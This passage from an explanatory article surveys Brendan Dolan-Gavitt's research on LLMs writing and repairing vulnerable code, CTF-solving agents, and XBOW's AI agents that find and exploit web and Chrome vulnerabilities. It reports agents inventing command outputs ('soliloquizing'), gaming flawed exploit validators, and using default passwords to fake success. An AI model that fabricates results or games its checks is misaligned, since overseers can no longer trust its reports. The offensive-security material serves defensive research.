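Real software was harder. The team chose 12 publicly reported vulnerabilities in three widely used C libraries for reading image files and XML documents. Some source files had over 15,000 lines, far more than the models could take in, so the team's software cut the prompt down to the faulty function and whatever else would fit. It also gave the models the location of the fix, taken from the developers' own patch, although finding that location is a large part of the work in practice.

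The models produced a patch that passed every test for 8 of the 12 bugs. ExtractFix, an earlier repair tool that does not use LLMs, had done so for 10. But passing the tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct. The team read each model's highest-confidence patch for each bug, 38 in all, and judged 24 of them unreasonable. For two of the eight "repaired" bugs, none of these patches was reasonable. Some patches stopped the crash but introduced a new bug that the project's tests did not cover. The team also searched their own model's training data and found the correct fix for one of the bugs. The commercial models may also have been trained on correct fixes, but nobody outside the companies could check.

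*VulnRepairEval* (2025) updates this result with a stricter test that runs a real exploit against the patched program. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired about 22 per cent of the vulnerabilities, while several others, including GPT-4o, repaired none. Versions of the same model that reason step by step before answering did considerably better than versions that answer at once. The 22 per cent figure is not directly comparable with 8 out of 12, because in 2021 a bug counted as repaired if any one of hundreds of attempts passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an old model, so its score should not be taken as the current limit.

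### Lost at C: students with and without an assistant

The Copilot study counted the flaws in code that Copilot wrote alone, without comparing it to code written by programmers, who also introduce bugs. In normal use, a programmer reads each suggestion and may edit or reject it.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, including Dolan-Gavitt, Karri and Garg, therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Lost at C* (2022). Of 105 people who signed up, nearly all of them students, 58 completed code for analysis, 29 with an assistant and 29 without. They had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The team built the assistant to imitate Copilot and ran it on one of the Codex models. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

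For bugs, they used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a treatment's side effects are not much worse than those of the alternative. If μ₁ is the average number of severe bugs per line with the assistant and μ₀ the average without it, the test tries to rule out that

μ₁ > 1.1 × μ₀

The team had decided in advance to tolerate up to 10 per cent more bugs from the assisted group. For functions that compiled, they could rule out a larger increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was 22 per cent lower.

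The assisted students did have more severe bugs in total. Their compiling functions contained 451, against 290 for the others, mostly because they finished more functions, 204 against 139. The rates per function were 2.21 and 2.09.

The team also traced where the assisted group's bugs came from. The students had typed 60 per cent of the code and introduced 63 per cent of the bugs. The rest came from suggestions, either word for word or after editing, so suggested code had bugs at about the same rate as code the students typed. One common mistake was to store a pointer to an item's name instead of copying the name, which causes trouble if the program later frees that memory. Of the 24 assisted students who made this mistake, 17 had first seen it in a suggestion. When a student made it first, the assistant often suggested it again elsewhere.

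These findings are consistent with the Copilot study. A tool can write vulnerable code 40 per cent of the time in risky situations and still be no worse than its user, if the user makes mistakes at a similar rate. *Lost at C* does undermine the inference that Copilot makes software less secure because it writes vulnerable code.

The paper overstates the safety of LLMs when it states that they "do not introduce new security risks". The trial covered one small assignment in one language, and a 10 per cent increase in severe bugs would have counted as acceptable. Experienced developers might also write safer code than the assistant does, so accepting its suggestions could make their work worse. Sandoval and colleagues asked for larger studies with more varied participants.

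### FauxPilot: an assistant that runs locally

Another worry about Copilot was that it sends parts of the user's code to a company's servers, which some employers forbid. In the summer of 2022, Dolan-Gavitt released FauxPilot, an alternative that people can run on their own machines. According to NYU Center for Cyber Security's *FauxPilot*, he told The Register that it would suit people with privacy concerns or with "corporate policies that prevent them from sending their code to a third-party".

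Running the model locally solves this problem because the code stays on the user's own machines. According to the NYU page, FauxPilot also reduces the risk of copyright claims because it does not use Codex. That benefit is less certain, since it depends on what code the replacement model was trained on. A local model may also be just as likely as a remote one to suggest vulnerable code.

### From writing code to hacking

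By 2024 Dolan-Gavitt and his NYU colleagues were asking whether LLMs could break into systems. To do this, a model has to examine a program, try something, read the result and try again, rather than just complete a file. An AI agent is an LLM that runs tools and commands in a loop like this to carry out a task.

Capture the flag contests suit such a test because a program can check whether the agent has found the right flag. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 200 challenges from the 2017 to 2023 editions of NYU's CSAW contest and made sure each could still be solved. Dolan-Gavitt was one of four authors who contributed equally. The challenges cover cryptography, digital forensics, web attacks, reverse engineering, exploits for compiled programs, and a miscellaneous category.

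The agent received the same description and files as a human contestant, plus a Linux machine where it could run commands and install software. For challenges with compiled programs, it also had a decompiler, which turns machine code back into readable code. It could submit a flag for checking or give up. Each model had five attempts at each challenge and needed only one success to solve it.

The success rates for each category work out at the following totals:

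| Model | Challenges solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 |
| Claude 3 | 8 |
| Mixtral | 0 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0 |

GPT-4 did best at reverse engineering, where it solved 5 of 51 challenges, and it solved none of the 52 in cryptography. Agents often gave up, but none refused on ethical grounds.

Shao and colleagues highlighted the 2022 final, where Claude 3 would have scored 1,500 points against a median of 1,321 for the human teams. This is a weak basis for comparing it with people, because a single hard challenge was worth up to 500 points and the same model scored nothing in either round of 2023. Published solutions to the older challenges may also have been in the models' training data.

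Dolan-Gavitt and 15 co-authors from NYU, Princeton and elsewhere later built an agent called EnIGMA. Security experts rely on interactive tools such as debuggers, which pause a running program so that the user can inspect it, but these tools were awkward for an LLM that handles only text. The team started from SWE-agent, an existing software engineering agent, and gave it versions of the tools that it could operate through text commands.

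They tested EnIGMA on 390 challenges from four collections, and it solved more than three times as many as earlier agents, according to NYU Tandon School of Engineering. GPT-4 had solved only 5 per cent of the NYU challenges a few months before, so a threefold gain could still leave most of them unsolved. The best model at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several generations of models have followed, so the scores of both projects don't show what an agent can do today.

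The team also noticed a failure they called soliloquizing. The model sometimes made up the result of a command instead of running it, then carried on as if the result were real. In a CTF this does little harm, because an invented flag fails the check. Ordinary software has no flags, so someone has to devise another way to check that an agent's break-in is real.

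## Work at XBOW on AI agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities

Dolan-Gavitt took up this problem at XBOW, a company whose AI agents attack web applications so that the owners can fix vulnerabilities before criminals find them. Its founder, Oege de Moor, announced the product on 15 July 2024 in *Introducing XBOW*. Two days later XBOW published Dolan-Gavitt's blog post *Breaking Crypto with XBOW*, so he was working with the company by then. A biography on the Smashing Security podcast's website describes him as on leave from NYU. A later Smashing Security biography calls him a Distinguished Engineer at XBOW and describes his time at NYU as over.

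Some pages overstate Dolan-Gavitt's role at XBOW. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* says he "leads XBOW", and XBOW's *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever* calls him a co-founder. But XBOW's *Cyber Defenders and Attackers Turn to AI* names Oege de Moor as founder and chief executive, and an XBOW team page lists Dolan-Gavitt as an AI researcher, with other people in charge of security, AI and engineering. Investor Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor* credits de Moor with creating GitHub Copilot, the code assistant that Dolan-Gavitt and his NYU colleagues had tested for vulnerabilities in 2021.

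XBOW first tried its agents on practice exercises. According to de Moor, they solved 75 per cent of 543 web security exercises that training companies had designed for professionals. XBOW then gave 104 exercises to its agents and to five professional testers. The agents solved 85 per cent in 28 minutes. The most experienced tester also solved 85 per cent, but took 40 hours, and the other four solved 59 per cent or less. In one exercise, the agents decrypted a cookie in 17.5 minutes by comparing the server's error messages (XBOW, 2026). Dolan-Gavitt had taught that attack at NYU as the hardest in his cryptography unit, and said he was "shocked". XBOW ran these tests itself, and every exercise contains a vulnerability, so the scores can't measure how often the agents would report one that isn't there.

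### Why running commands does not cure false positives

On 7 August 2025, Dolan-Gavitt gave a talk titled *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. LLMs that read code report many false positives, or vulnerabilities that do not exist. Dolan-Gavitt said that letting a model run commands and test its own suspicions does not eliminate false positives. In one of his examples, an agent seemed to have read the password file on the machine it was attacking, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read the one on its own machine.

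He explained the problem with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time. If only one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive still has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it. The same arithmetic applies to vulnerabilities. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 targets is vulnerable, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Write V for "the target is vulnerable" and R for "the detector reports it". Bayes' theorem gives:

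P(V | R) = P(R | V) × P(V) / P(R) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Among 100,000 targets, the detector reports 99 of the 100 vulnerable ones but also wrongly reports 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about 9 per cent of its reports are true. For 90 per cent to be true, it could wrongly report only about one in 9,000 sound targets.

An agent may need many tries to find a vulnerability, and each try is another chance to report a false one. If each try on a target with no vulnerabilities had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a false report, 100 tries would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

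### Validators

XBOW uses validators, rather than the model's opinion, to decide whether a claimed exploit worked. A validator is a fixed, non-AI program that tests evidence the agent must supply.

One kind of validator uses a flag, as in the CTF contests that Dolan-Gavitt and his NYU colleagues had already used to grade agents in NYU CTF Bench. Before the attack, XBOW plants a long random string where no outsider should be able to reach it, which could be in a file outside the folders that the website serves, in a database, or on a web server on the target's internal network. If the agent returns the string, it has almost certainly broken in, because it could not have guessed the string. The agent that read its own password file would have failed this check.

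XBOW can plant a string only in a system it controls or whose owner cooperates. For other websites, the validator repeats the attack. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in an automated browser and checks that a particular pop-up appears on the right site. For an SQL injection, the agent supplies two requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and another that should make it pause for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. Unlike an ordinary scanner, which follows a fixed script, an LLM agent can work out how to produce the required evidence on an unfamiliar site.

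Agents found several flaws in the validators. One version of the cross-site scripting check did not verify what kind of address it had received, so an agent submitted one that created the pop-up without involving the target. In another version, the team had switched off a browser rule that keeps websites from interfering with one another, and an agent got a false result by rewriting the browser's history. Dolan-Gavitt called LLMs "weird little gremlins" and said that cheating is easier than finding a new vulnerability. Planted strings are harder to cheat than checks that repeat an attack.

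A strict validator also rejects some real vulnerabilities. Suppose an agent reports that it can read any file on a server. The validator could accept a single request that returns the password file, but this would let in more false positives. It could instead require a program that fetches any file the validator specifies, though some real flaws would fail that test.

In a post about its bug-hunting, XBOW wrote that it sometimes uses an LLM for validation and sometimes a purpose-built program.

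### The Docker Hub scan

Validators made it practical to attack thousands of applications, because people no longer had to sort through every failed attempt. The team found applications on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software that anyone can download. They collected data on about 25 million entries and ranked them by how likely each was to be a realistic web application, using download counts, ratings and the judgement of the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

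They ran the chosen applications on their own machines, planted strings in them and gave the agents the source code, which improved the results. They also changed the default passwords, because otherwise the agents "solved" many targets by logging in as the administrator. The agents then attacked each application 100 times for each of four kinds of vulnerability, except SQL injection where the application had no database.

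By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, and 22 of them had received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About 650 more issues were still unreported. The advance summary, XBOW's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), gives "over 200" previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was probably an earlier count, since the reported vulnerabilities and the backlog total more than 800.

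Reflected cross-site scripting, which usually works only if the victim opens a crafted link, accounted for 46 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities. About 6 per cent let an attacker run code on the server, which is much more serious. The affected programs included Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server, and GeoServer, which publishes maps.

The scan is strong evidence that agents can find real vulnerabilities in bulk, but "zero false positives" overstates the result. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that an agent can retrieve a planted string through a feature that works as intended. For example, software for home storage devices often lets its users read any file on the device. The scan also couldn't measure how many vulnerabilities the agents missed, a problem LAVA had addressed for earlier tools.

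### Flaws with no simple check

A planted string can confirm only flaws that leak information. Many logic flaws break a rule specific to one application. If a shopper can set an item's price to zero, no secret leaks and nothing crashes, so a validator would need a rule that shoppers may not set prices. Dolan-Gavitt listed such flaws among the limits of the method.

A person can sometimes set up a test so that exploiting a logic flaw leaks a planted string. In a test of the project management program Redmine, XBOW staff placed strings by hand in parts of the program that the agent's account was not allowed to see. The agent got around the access rules and retrieved one. But the staff first had to work out which information each user should be able to see, so they had supplied the rule that defined a leak.

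Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) suggests how much difference such a rule makes. An oracle here is an automatic test that recognises a bug. Fleischer, Matrosov and colleagues tried four ways of using LLMs to find logic bugs. They tried each method three times on each of 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in programs such as the database SQLite.

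Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was first told which rule the program broke. In the most successful method, which found all 21 bugs, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code obeyed the rule and looked for a bug wherever the proof failed. Code review by an agent found 20, symbolic execution found 13, and fuzzing with checks written by the model found one. Without the rule, code review found 11 and the proofs found 8.

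So the model could usually find the flaw once it had the rule the program was supposed to follow, and working out that rule was a large part of the difficulty. Newer models are better at this. Without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, while Mythos 5.2 found 15. However, the set of bugs is small, and the newer models have memorized some of them from training.

The study tested whether models could find bugs, not whether they could confirm new ones without human help. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked experienced Rust programmers to check a flaw in the Rust compiler before reporting it. Other candidates were still waiting to be checked, so that the maintainers would not receive a flood of poor reports.

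False positives have also become less common since the 2025 talk, when Dolan-Gavitt advised people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon. Anthropic used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings the model had rated high or critical and confirmed over 90 per cent as valid, CyberScoop reported. Some of the reviewers worked for Anthropic, and the figure doesn't cover the thousands of findings that nobody had reviewed, but it is far higher than the 9 per cent in the example above. In the talk, Dolan-Gavitt had said his advice might change, pointing to LLMs that had checked their own proofs well enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

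### The HackerOne ranking

XBOW also tried its agents on companies' live websites through HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a reward. The agents topped the platform's US leaderboard, which no AI system had done before. In March 2026 XBOW wrote that they had also topped the global one.

NYU Tandon gives a count of 285 vulnerabilities, while the March 2026 post gives more than 1,060. The larger number is what XBOW submitted, and not all of those were necessarily confirmed, because a company may reject a submission or already know about the flaw. According to XBOW, the ranking depends on the vulnerabilities that companies accept. The 285 may be a count of accepted reports or an earlier total.

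Critics objected that the leaderboard does not rank hunters by money earned, and that XBOW mostly reported to programmes that pay nothing, where it had little competition. If so, first place is weak evidence that the agents are better than the best human hunters. It does show that the agents can find flaws that the owners of working websites consider real.

XBOW described these findings as fully automated. People reviewed each report before submission to make sure it followed the rules, but took no part in finding or exploiting the vulnerability.

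### The Chrome exploit

In August 2026 Dolan-Gavitt used agents on a much harder target, Google's Chrome browser. Chrome runs the code in a web page inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between the page and the rest of the computer. Attackers therefore have to combine several vulnerabilities into a sequence called a full chain. XBOW's chain used three vulnerabilities that Google had not yet fixed, and on Windows it could run a program outside both sandboxes as soon as the user loaded a page. XBOW reported all three to Google, which fixed them and paid $250,000.

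Dolan-Gavitt wrote in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) that the work took from 2 to 7 August and used about $40,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI's API prices. He estimated that before LLMs, a full chain took four people six to nine months.

The six days exclude a lot of preparation. XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first full chain took two months, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). The $40,000 covers only the model's use during those six days, not salaries or earlier work. The speed-up is probably large, but nobody has measured it by giving the same task to a team without AI.

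The award was the first for a full chain under rules Google introduced in April 2026. Google had already paid another researcher the same amount in 2025 for escaping Chrome's sandbox, as SecurityWeek reported in *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*.

The team divided the work into several narrower searches that ran in parallel, plus the task of joining the results, rather than asking one agent for a finished exploit. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first versions of each part. The researchers chose the targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' results, redirected unproductive searches and decided which parts to combine. They also had backups ready, so when they learned that Google already knew about one vulnerability, they swapped in another without rebuilding the rest.

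The Hacker News names Dolan-Gavitt as the researcher who built the chain with the agents, and Google's release notes credit him with two of the three vulnerabilities. But his own account attributes the decisions to "XBOW researchers".

In a press release carried in Chinese by 中央社 as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), XBOW describes the award as the first of its kind for an autonomous offensive security platform. The agents carried out long technical tasks by themselves, but experts directed the project throughout. "Autonomous" fits the Docker Hub and HackerOne work better, because there people prepared the targets or reviewed the reports and the agents did the hacking. The Chrome result shows how much a skilled researcher can do with agents, but not what the agents would have achieved without one.

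Other groups have reached similar results. Later in October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had helped build. One ran code through Chrome after a single click.

### His views on attack and defence

Dolan-Gavitt has discussed the wider effects of these tools in interviews, which XBOW has summarised on its website. The summaries are undated and paraphrase him.

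In the interview for *Why Claude Mythos Changes Cybersecurity Forever*, he told Gabe Fleisher that AI is changing the cost, speed and scale of attacks. Work that took specialists weeks can now take hours, and an agent can spend days on a vulnerability that once looked too limited to be worth the effort. They also discussed Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave makers of critical software early access to Mythos so they could fix vulnerabilities first. He argued that restricting access for a time may help defenders, but that comparable tools will probably spread quickly, before organisations can fix every vulnerable system. In the longer run, he expects defenders to benefit too, by testing their systems continuously and fixing flaws earlier.

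Dolan-Gavitt said on a podcast, summarised in XBOW's *War Stories with Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, that fixed validators are essential for now, though LLMs may eventually do some of the validation. He also argued that agents work best with structured tools and human oversight.

XBOW sells continuous testing by AI agents, so Dolan-Gavitt has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need it. But his worry about slow repairs has independent support. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic blames the delay on the limited number of people who can check, report and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic also sells AI models, but it was describing a problem that its own tool had made worse. XBOW ran into the same problem in 2025, when Dolan-Gavitt said that the hardest part of the Docker Hub project to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them reports. The maintainers of one map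 server, MapProxy, had not replied after 90 days, although the vulnerable program was running on public websites.
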